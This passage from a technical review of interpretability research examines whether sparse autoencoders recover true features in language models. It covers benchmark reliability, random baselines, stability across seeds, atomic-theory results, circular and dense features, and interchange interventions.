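- For interpretability, the language model GPT-4o-mini describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to pick out activating texts from random ones. Guessing gives 0.5.
- For probing, a program picks the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and trains a classifier on it. Guessing again gives 0.5.
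- For editing, a program replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The language model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

The table shows three of the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active per token:

| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
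| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the SAE with directions near their random start scored 0.88. With random encoder weights, about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7. One plausible reason is that, among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

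Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs "match" the trained ones, which is too strong. The main scores they report come from whichever partly random version did best on each measure, and no single version matches the trained SAEs on all of them. In their own significance tests, the trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the ties come from tests that could not have shown a difference. On layer 19 of the same model, for example, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for editing.

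The version that comes closest is also less random than it sounds, because an SAE can learn a good deal while staying "near" its random start. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per representation at this layer, and in so many dimensions a random direction r is almost at right angles to any given feature f. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it, and a cosine of 0.6 with f. The best match to f among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09.

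Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. When they required a cosine of 0.95, reconstruction fell to 0.69, but probing fell only to 0.64 and editing only to 0.68. Even this limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, so the versions whose directions or encoder weights were frozen are better evidence. Those versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing but only slightly worse on probing.

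Relying on these scores is still a serious problem, because an SAE with random directions can reach a probing score of 0.69, which could be mistaken for evidence that it has found a concept. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend training the same handicapped versions alongside any new design.

### Features that come in families

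Real concepts depend on one another, unlike the 3,200 random features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial dataset with more structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Most features are arranged in trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. Some features also tend to occur together.

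The SAEs had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of true features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same to hold for SAEs on real language models. Training can push an SAE that is too small to merge features, as in the beak and claw example. The matching score was also stricter, because it paired features with latents one to one and averaged the cosines of the pairs. A merged latent could therefore count for the beak or the claw but not both.

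No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best matching scores but poor reconstructions. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what the earlier choices have left unexplained. This gave the best reconstructions but poor matching scores.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made their directions overlap more. Most SAEs reconstructed less well, as expected, but the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better while their matching scores fell. When directions overlap heavily, a flexible search can find a combination that fits without using the right features.

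The two researchers also tested each latent as a yes-or-no atom by comparing when it was active with when its feature was. The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the representations contained nearly all the information in a simple form that the SAEs did not fully extract. Part of the gap may come from thresholds, because each classifier's threshold was tuned for F1, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

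Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on this data too. With 20 active latents, the Top-K SAE had an average best cosine of 0.64 and the others 0.31 to 0.44, though all of them explained at least 77% of the variance. Top-K therefore still did best with the added structure. The other types may have scored low partly because of how they were trained. In a later study by Chanin, 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka ones, scored 0.56 to 0.79 for matching the true atoms on the same data, although this score is calculated differently from the average best cosine.

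### Grading the benchmarks

That later study, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), used artificial data to test scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. If a score measures quality, it should rank SAEs in roughly the same order as the matching score does, and it should rank a perfect SAE first. Chanin built the perfect SAE by giving it 4,096 true directions and the exact activations, and compared it with the 35 trained SAEs and some deliberately broken ones.

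Probing accuracy agreed fairly well with the matching score. Chanin wrote 92 probing tasks, some about a single feature and some about a logical combination, such as "(feature 12 AND feature 123) OR feature 1,037". Chanin included combinations because a human concept may not be a single feature for the network. For example, "the letter L" covers both a capital and a small letter. For features common enough for the SAEs to learn, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and matching score was between 0.48 and 0.87. But probing distinguished SAEs poorly when accuracy was near its maximum. When the classifier could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, whether its matching score was 0.56 or 0.79.

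Two other scores failed. Both remove latents and measure the damage, which sounds like a more demanding test than probing.

Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the latents that matter most for one class and checks whether only that classifier gets worse. With the standard ten latents removed, its results had a correlation of −0.03 with the matching score. The correlation was higher (0.42) when the classes were rare features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, so the method probably doesn't measure recovery.

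Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. With ten latents removed, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the matching score, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 removed, the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs with higher matching scores tended to score worse on this test.

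Testing interpretability and editing requires real text and a real language model, so Chanin could not use artificial data and instead made two broken versions of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One version kept the original encoder but had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
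|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Probing, larger set of tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the directions leaves the probing and interpretability scores unchanged because these tests use only the activations. Each latent is still active on exactly the same inputs, so the shuffled SAE's atoms are as good as before in the logical sense. They are useless in the signal-processing sense, because every latent now adds some other latent's direction. A high probing or interpretability score is therefore evidence about when a latent is active, but not about whether its direction is right.

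The random SAE is a more realistic baseline than 0.5. It scores about 0.74 for probing and 0.69 for interpretability, so a score of 0.75 for a new SAE is not impressive.

Both broken SAEs fail the editing test, but the handicapped versions of Korznikov and colleagues did much better on it. Korznikov and colleagues trained the rest of each SAE around the random part, so it had a chance to compensate. The editing test can therefore detect a ruined SAE, but passing it doesn't show that an SAE is good.

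Even a valid score can be too noisy to use. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each, and only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the four designs. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction scores are the most repeatable, but a design can beat others on reconstruction and do worse on recovery, as Matching Pursuit does. The other three were editing and two versions of the larger probing test, which uses 113 datasets. Chanin recommends that probing test over the other indirect scores and advises against using the two removal scores.

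### Is artificial data a fair test?

Real representations may differ from the simulated ones. Their concepts may lie on circles rather than along single directions, or depend on each other in ways nobody has thought to simulate. An SAE that fails on random directions might therefore do well on real ones, or vice versa.

Korznikov and colleagues reply that independent features should be the easy case, so if three of four types fail there, realistic complications would only make things harder. This doesn't follow, because their data may have more interference between features than real data does. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference typically shifts the reading of an absent feature by about half the strength of a present one. Among 3,180 absent features, dozens would then look as strong as a present one. In the data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the typical interference is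 only about a fifth of a feature's strength. A language model with thousands of dimensions may also have less interference than the 100-dimensional test, but that depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a more careful argument. Their data satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction, the situation SAEs were designed for, so a failure can't be blamed on the hypothesis being false. They also point out that several known patterns from real language models appear in their data without being built in. On both their data and real benchmarks, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstructions, Matching Pursuit SAEs do badly despite good ones, and classifiers trained with labels beat SAEs.

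These parallels between artificial results and real benchmarks are encouraging, but the reliability of those benchmarks is in doubt. The two researchers concede that nobody knows how many features to set, or how much they should overlap or correlate, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns".

The correlations depend on the settings of the data. Chanin repeated the benchmark test on three variants of the data, in which features were rarer, more common or more variable in strength. Among the trained SAEs, the correlation with the matching score ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 for spurious correlation removal and from 0.00 to 1.00 for probing. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs, but they make it hard to treat any one correlation as a property of the benchmark.

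An SAE that recovers artificial features may still fail on real ones. Most SAEs here failed to recover the artificial features despite good reconstruction, so good reconstruction on real data doesn't prove that an SAE has recovered the true features. When the true features are unknown, researchers can still check whether SAEs agree with each other. Chanin cites a study in which two training runs shared only about 30% of their features.

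### When the model has not learned the concept

In all these tests, the true features are present in the representation. But a language model may have learned only a rough version of a concept, and then even a perfect SAE could not find the exact one. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) examined concepts that a model has to learn from examples in its prompt.

Each example is an item with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule determines its label. The rule either joins conditions with AND, as in "attribute 1 is at least medium AND attribute 5 is at most medium", joins them with OR, or requires at least m of K conditions to hold, like the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from network weights. The model is given 100 or 200 labeled items and told which of the three forms the rule has. Liu and colleagues checked every possible rule of that form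 and found that only one fit the examples for 47 of the 48 hidden rules with 100 examples, and for all 48 with 200.

Liu and colleagues tested four open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to label new items and, separately, state the rule. The researchers then applied the stated rule to the same kind of items. Guessing would be right half the time.

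| Form of the rule | Model's predictions | Model's stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 72–83% | 52–63% |
| OR | 69–80% | 50–51% |
| At least m of K | 67–73% | 51–53% |

The models did not predict every label correctly, as they would have if they had learned the exact concept and applied it reliably, so they had at best an approximation of it. The rules they stated were worse approximations. The study did not look inside the models, which could well represent more than they state.

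No model ever listed exactly the right attributes in its rule. The models included nearly every attribute, 6.6 to 7.5 on average, when at most three or four mattered. For the attributes that did matter, their usual error was to allow too many levels. Three of the four models set m too high whenever they got it wrong.

Superfluous attributes alone can make a rule almost worthless. Suppose a model gets the relevant part of the rule right but adds conditions on four irrelevant attributes, each allowing two of the attribute's three levels. If the conditions are joined by AND, the rule accepts only (2/3)⁴, or 20%, of the items it should accept. It still rejects everything it should reject, so it is right on 60% of a balanced test. If they are joined by OR, the rule accepts everything it should but rejects only (1/3)⁴, or about 1%, of the rest, so it is right on 51%. Both figures are close to what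 Liu and colleagues observed.

They next gave the models parts of the answer and counted how often the stated rule was fully equivalent to the true one. Naming the relevant attributes helped with AND, where 19% to 84% of the rules were then correct, but not with the other two forms. Adding the permitted levels raised the share of correct rules to 97% or more for AND and 81% or more for OR. These results are less impressive than they look, because the attributes and levels together are the complete rule for these two forms, and a model only has to copy them.

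False hints reveal more about whether the models check hints against the examples. When Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each attribute's list, the examples still contradicted the hint, so a model that checked could have corrected the error. The share of correct rules fell to between 31% and 97% for AND, and to 38% or less for OR. Only the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, still did well on AND, with 97%. The models seem to have mostly copied the hint without checking it. Asking them to reason briefly, or to criticize and revise their first answer, did not reliably improve their rules.

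Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 concepts of the "m of K" form, both to state the rule and to predict labels. On new concepts of this form, it stated 97% of the rules and predicted 98% of the labels correctly. It did about as well on AND and OR concepts, which were not part of the training. When they trained it only to state rules, it still got 96% of them right but predicted only 50% of the labels correctly, so a model can state the right rule without using it to predict. The drop may have occurred because the model had seen no examples of that kind of answer.

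## Does a network have one true set of atoms?

Researchers built a true set of atoms into the artificial tests, but a real network may not have one. If it does, two good searches of the network should find the same atoms, so researchers compare SAEs with each other. If the SAEs disagree, the network may have no single true set, or the search may just be poor. Agreement wouldn't prove that a true set exists, because other methods also give consistent results. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, gives the same directions every time on the same data, but few people would call those the network's atoms.

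### Same data, different latents

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. To compare two SAEs, they paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

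For the small language model Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, an average of about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap fell when SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than Top-K ones.

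Many of the unshared latents had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of latents is a useful way to divide up a representation, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

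The cutoff of 0.7, which several later studies also use, is lenient. The merged beak-and-claw direction from the artificial example has a cosine of 0.71 with the pure beak direction, so two SAEs can count as sharing a latent that stands for "beak" in one and "beak or claw" in the other.

### What changes from run to run

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents recur. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

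The unstable latents were active less often and responded more to spelling than to meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing them barely affected reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. An explanation of a typical input can therefore omit them with little loss, though a user may be looking for one of the rare cases they respond to.

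A small artificial example suggests why some latents are unstable. Of its 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in random directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but recovered the features in the plane only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE found the plane, but the directions it learned within the plane differed from run to run. Any direction in a plane is a weighted sum of two others, so many different sets of latents can reconstruct the same points.

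Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The region spanned by one run's unstable latents also fits those of other runs well. But this region is much bigger than a plane, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole representation, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent. If it does explain many of them, GPT-2 has one reproducible set of atoms for part of its representation and only a reproducible region for the rest.

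They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hardly any of the latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that description scores miss.

### Can a better search remove the disagreement?

As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Changing the type of SAE helps more. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but they explained less of the variance than Top-K SAEs (83% compared with 89%).

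Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. A normal encoder estimates all activations in one step. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. It computes the activations for each input through repeated small corrections, then updates the directions. On artificial data, it recovered nearly all the true directions, even in settings where ordinary SAEs failed. On two image models and two small language models, its matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. That is 17.6% above the average of six other methods but only 1.9% above the best of them.

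In the artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery (0.90). In a real network, a stronger search may also find concepts that the network can't access, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder.

ConSDL doesn't settle how fine the atoms should be, either. In an image model, a small ConSDL dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six related ones, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes. Across all four models, ConSDL's latents were also more likely to have several counterparts in a larger dictionary, so its atoms depended more on dictionary size even though it agreed best between seeds.

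In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was usually very close to that of the reference, but the latents could still be mostly different. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B shared only 29% of its latents with the reference, up from 2% with 5 million tokens. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

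The overlap between independent runs might be lower still. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights. The paper also proves that the two SAEs must converge on the same latents as data increases, but the proof assumes that the training objective has only one best set of latents, which is the point in question.

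### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues assume that true atoms exist, work out what SAEs should then find, and check whether they find it. They postulate that the sum f(x) = Az(x) holds exactly for every input, where A contains M directions and z(x) lists their strengths, of which at most K are positive and none are negative. So that different sparse lists give different sums, A must satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

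Now suppose that someone describes the same representations exactly with another dictionary of this kind, f(x) = Bu(x). It has m directions and uses at most k of them per input. If the inputs are varied enough, the theorem says:

- k is at least K, so no exact dictionary gives shorter descriptions.
- If m < M, then k ≥ 2K. A dictionary with even one atom fewer needs at least twice as many atoms for some input.
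- If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their atoms.

Larger dictionaries with equally long or longer descriptions are not covered.

"Varied enough" is a demanding condition. Suppose each picture in a set shows one coloured shape, with three possible colours and four possible shapes. Seven atoms, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every picture, two at a time. If every colour and shape always has strength 1, twelve directions such as "red square" do better, because each picture needs only one atom. The theorem does not apply here because the pictures are too uniform. A pale red square, with strength 0.3 for red and 1 for square, does not match any multiple of the old "red square" direction. If the strengths vary freely, no finite number of such compounds can describe every picture with one atom each.

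Peng and colleagues call the condition K-richness. Every combination of K atoms must occur, including red with blue, and the strengths of the atoms in each combination must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Real text can only approximate this, because a model with a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, and finitely many points always fit into finitely many slices.

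### Why a small dictionary might still find true atoms

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than a network has atoms, and they don't reconstruct activations exactly. The "sidewalktree" example suggests why they could still find true atoms. Suppose "tree" has the direction (1, 0) and "sidewalk" has the direction (0, 1). Someone who usually sees both together might choose the words "sidewalktree", (0.71, 0.71), and "nosidewalk", (0, −1). These words can exactly describe a tree with a sidewalk or a tree alone. But strengths can't be negative, so their best description of a sidewalk alone is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. "Tree" and "sidewalk" are also a two-word dictionary, and they describe all three scenes without error.

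With room for only one word, "sidewalktree" could still win, as the merged direction for beak and claw did. The theory therefore predicts true atoms only for concepts that are common enough to deserve their own place. In an SAE with m latents and a suitable K, an atom that is active with probability p is sure to be found if

p ≥ C × T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of the probabilities of all atoms rarer than the m-th most common one, and C is a constant. This is the recovery principle. As an SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common.

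The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only as the square root of m, so quadrupling the SAE's size only doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than guaranteed.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, which other programs use to search or compare texts. The researchers trained Top-K SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of 90 million texts.

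The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE also appear in every larger one. In the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% of latents (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 at each of the five larger sizes. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

This is compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, because a small SAE mostly learns common concepts. The persistent 72.6% is about 2,970 latents, or 2.3% of the number in the largest SAE. The test cannot show whether the largest SAE's other latents would persist, because there was no larger SAE to compare it with. It also doesn't show what the other 27.4% of the small SAE's latents are. They might be mixtures that later separate, as the theory suggests, or accidents of training. Because the cutoff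 was lenient, some of the persistent latents could be mixtures too.

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share latents for concepts that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five text datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%. So similar data alone does not explain the overlap, and the reproducibility of latents does not merely reflect the use of one dataset. Still, principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be at right angles to each other, and when two of them account for similar amounts of variation, a small change in the data can rotate both.

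The third prediction is that a broad concept that splits in a medium-sized SAE returns in a large one. Researchers picked the latent that best matched "starts with a" in Gemini SAEs of different sizes and checked how often it was active on four groups of such inputs:

| SAE size | ab… | ah… | ap… | as… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

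In the medium SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced the latent for "a". Peng and colleagues compare them to molecules, because each latent's direction mixes the atom for "a" with the atom for the longer prefix. In the largest SAE, the atom for "a" had its own latent again. Recovery across letter prefixes, places and species was also best in the two largest SAEs.

But those two sizes were also the only ones with K = 128, while the smaller SAEs had K = 32 or 64. When the researchers raised K in the small SAEs to match, the dip for "a" disappeared. The concept seems to have been lost because too few latents could be active at once, not because the SAE was too small. This fits the finding that absorption becomes rarer as K grows. It supports the case for atoms, since the broad concept was never really gone, but it makes the prediction about size less impressive.

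None of the three tests compares SAEs that differ only in seed, and a wide range of results would satisfy the prediction of "many" latents. The type of model also matters, because an embedding is a network's final output, while a language model that writes text passes its representations through many further layers. Peng and colleagues propose testing those internal representations next.

They also compared the two models. About 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 latents in each model's largest SAE had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher with those of a latent in the other model. Shared latents covered subjects as specific as mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities. Peng and colleagues speculate that all good models may draw on one set of atoms, but with an overlap of only 8%, most of that set has yet to be found.

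### Unique descriptions from a given dictionary

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, report much higher figures for uniqueness, but they answer a different question. The paper takes a dictionary as given and asks whether each representation has only one sparse description in it. Let μ be the largest overlap between two atoms, meaning the size of their dot product when both have length 1. The description is unique if

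μ < 1/(2K − 1).

To see why, suppose that two different descriptions give the same representation. Their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries, and the corresponding atoms, weighted by these entries, must cancel out. Take the atom with the largest entry. Each of the other atoms can cancel at most a share μ of it, so together they can cancel at most a share (2K − 1)μ, which isn't enough if (2K − 1)μ is less than 1.

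Hu and colleagues trained SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and more than 99.8% of the atoms met this condition, compared with 68.2% of latents in previously published SAEs and 0.5% of neurons. But the researchers use a corrected dot product, which they calculate from the dictionary itself and which makes its atoms closer to perpendicular.

A dictionary can fail the condition and still give unique representations. The beak, wheel and flame directions from the two-neuron example fail because they overlap by 0.5 and the limit for K = 2 is 1/3, yet every pair of positive strengths there has its own representation. Meeting the condition doesn't show that the dictionary is unique, because two people with different dictionaries could each have exactly one way to describe every scene. To show that the atoms themselves are unique, Hu and colleagues would have to show that separate runs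 find the same ones.

### Days on a circle

All these dictionaries assign one number to each atom. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some concepts need more than one. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if a rotation and a shift can separate it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A location might separate into latitude and longitude, and a dog's breed into one direction per breed. A circle can't be separated in either way. If the first coordinate on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

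Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circles to add days or months. Neighbouring days on the circle are about 51 degrees apart, so adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. If the days were seven unrelated atoms, the model would need a separate rule for each starting day.

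Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for colours, ages and temperatures as well in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*). Moving a representation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly.

Curves would also partly explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. An SAE can represent a curve with a few latents that together span the region around it, or with many latents that are each active on a short stretch. The stretches can begin anywhere, so two runs may divide the same curve at different points and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs use an untidy mixture of both solutions. On this view, the curve is the unit to look for, and no single set of latents is the true one.

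Two replies limit how much the circles prove. Engels and colleagues themselves point out that a circle lies in a plane, so the representation can still be a sum of sparse parts. They reject only the claim that every part is one-dimensional.

Peng and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary atoms can produce such curves. Suppose each day has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and "Tuesday" also weakly activates the atoms for Monday and Wednesday. Neighbouring days then have similar representations, and the seven days form a circle in the plane that captures most of the variation. In their embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced curves for dates and colours.

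The two accounts differ in how many dimensions the days occupy. Seven directions at right angles need seven dimensions. If the days occupied only a plane, seven atoms for them would violate the postulate, because some weighted sum of any three directions in a plane is zero. Under the atomic theory, a circle can therefore only be the most visible part of something with more dimensions. One of the circles that Engels and colleagues found appears in the second and third principal components of its group, so the group extends beyond the plane, though this doesn't show how far.

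### Atoms that are rarely off

Latents that are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens also fit the postulate poorly. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are an artifact of training in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the representations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents, which suggests the original ones reflected something in the model. Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token.

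Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a scale. If a dictionary contains both a and −a, equal strengths cancel, so A turns a non-zero list of strengths into zero, which violates the postulate. Allowing negative strengths would let one atom represent both directions, but the theory would need new proofs.

A few of these pairs do not seem to have a fixed meaning. In one text, the two latents of a pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. In another, they tracked healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other and had a language model judge which of the two ideas the continuation matched. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 71% when given examples from other texts. The latents may work like labels that the model reassigns in each text,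 though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to recognize. If the labels do change, a direction that is the same in every run can still fail to be an atom with one name.

### What a list of atoms could leave out

A complete set of atoms might not describe everything a network knows. A long enough list of directions would describe the whole computation, as some researchers have hoped, only if the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is true and the network represents all its features as directions. The many directions found so far support only the weak version, that it represents some features this way. SAEs are poorly suited to testing which version is true because they return directions whatever they are trained on, even a network with random weights.

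A program can contain knowledge that no single atom represents. Suppose a chess program searches many moves ahead and chooses one move because most of the lines it examined went better after that move. Some number in the program records the choice, but no single number has to represent the reason, which lies in the search as a whole.

Rules raise a similar problem. A network might have a direction for "knights move in an L", but something must apply that rule to the board. If applying each rule required another stored rule, the network would need infinitely many. At some point, the weights must produce the right moves without another stored rule.

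This argument shows only that a language model could work this way. A proponent of the strong version could also reply that the intermediate results of a search might each be a direction. That may be true, but a list of those results would explain the choice only together with the procedure that connects them.

One can also always add atoms to fit whatever structure turns up, such as seven directions for a circle. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one atom for each training example would reconstruct every example without explaining anything. The claim that a network is made of atoms is therefore falsifiable only if it limits how many atoms there are and how many each input may use. Peng and colleagues set both limits in their postulate, but nobody knows the values of these limits, M and K, for a real network.

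## Does the network use the atoms that the explanation names?

Even a correct list of atoms does not show which ones a network uses to compute its output. XOR ("exactly one of the two") is the simplest example, because a network can compute it in more than one way:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
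| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas agree with a correct XOR network on every input, so both have 100% fidelity. Looking inside the network may not show which formula it uses either. Suppose one layer has four neurons, one for each of the middle columns, but the output depends on only two of them. A probe would find all four values but would not show which two affect the output.

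### Swapping one inner value

To find out, a researcher has to change an inner value and see what happens to the output. A test of the "a AND b" neuron could go like this:

1. Run the network on a source input, a = 1 and b = 1, and record the neuron's value, which is 1.
2. Run it on a base input, a = 1 and b = 0. The output is 1.
3. Run the base input again, but set the neuron to the recorded 1. Leave the other neurons in the layer alone and let the later layers finish.
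4. Compare the output with each formula. Under the first, it should change to 0, because 1 AND NOT 1 is 0. Under the second, which does not contain "a AND b", it should stay at 1.

This is called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. VisionLogic's noise test instead intervenes on the photo, so it shows what switches a predicate off but not whether the output depends on that predicate.

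The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the swap. It needs a baseline, because a network can score well without using the neuron being tested. With four possible inputs, the "a AND b" neuron has 16 pairs. A network whose output doesn't depend on this neuron still matches the first formula on 11 of them (69%), because most swaps don't change the formula's output.

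### What it means to encode a formula

d'Avila Garcez and Odense define what it means for a network to encode a formula, and their definition has three parts. An encoding map links each state of the network to truth values, for example "atom A is true if neuron A is 1". The definition then considers only certain states, such as the input–output pairs of an ordinary network, or the states that a network with feedback settles into. Finally, an aggregation rule combines the truth values from all these states. The network encodes a formula if the result is exactly the set of truth assignments that make the formula true.

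In one example, two neurons, A and B, feed into each other. Wherever the network starts, it ends up alternating between both neurons active and both inactive, so it encodes "A if and only if B". The network is also a model of "A implies B", because that formula holds in both states. But it does not encode "A implies B", because the formula also allows A to be false while B is true, and the network never settles there.

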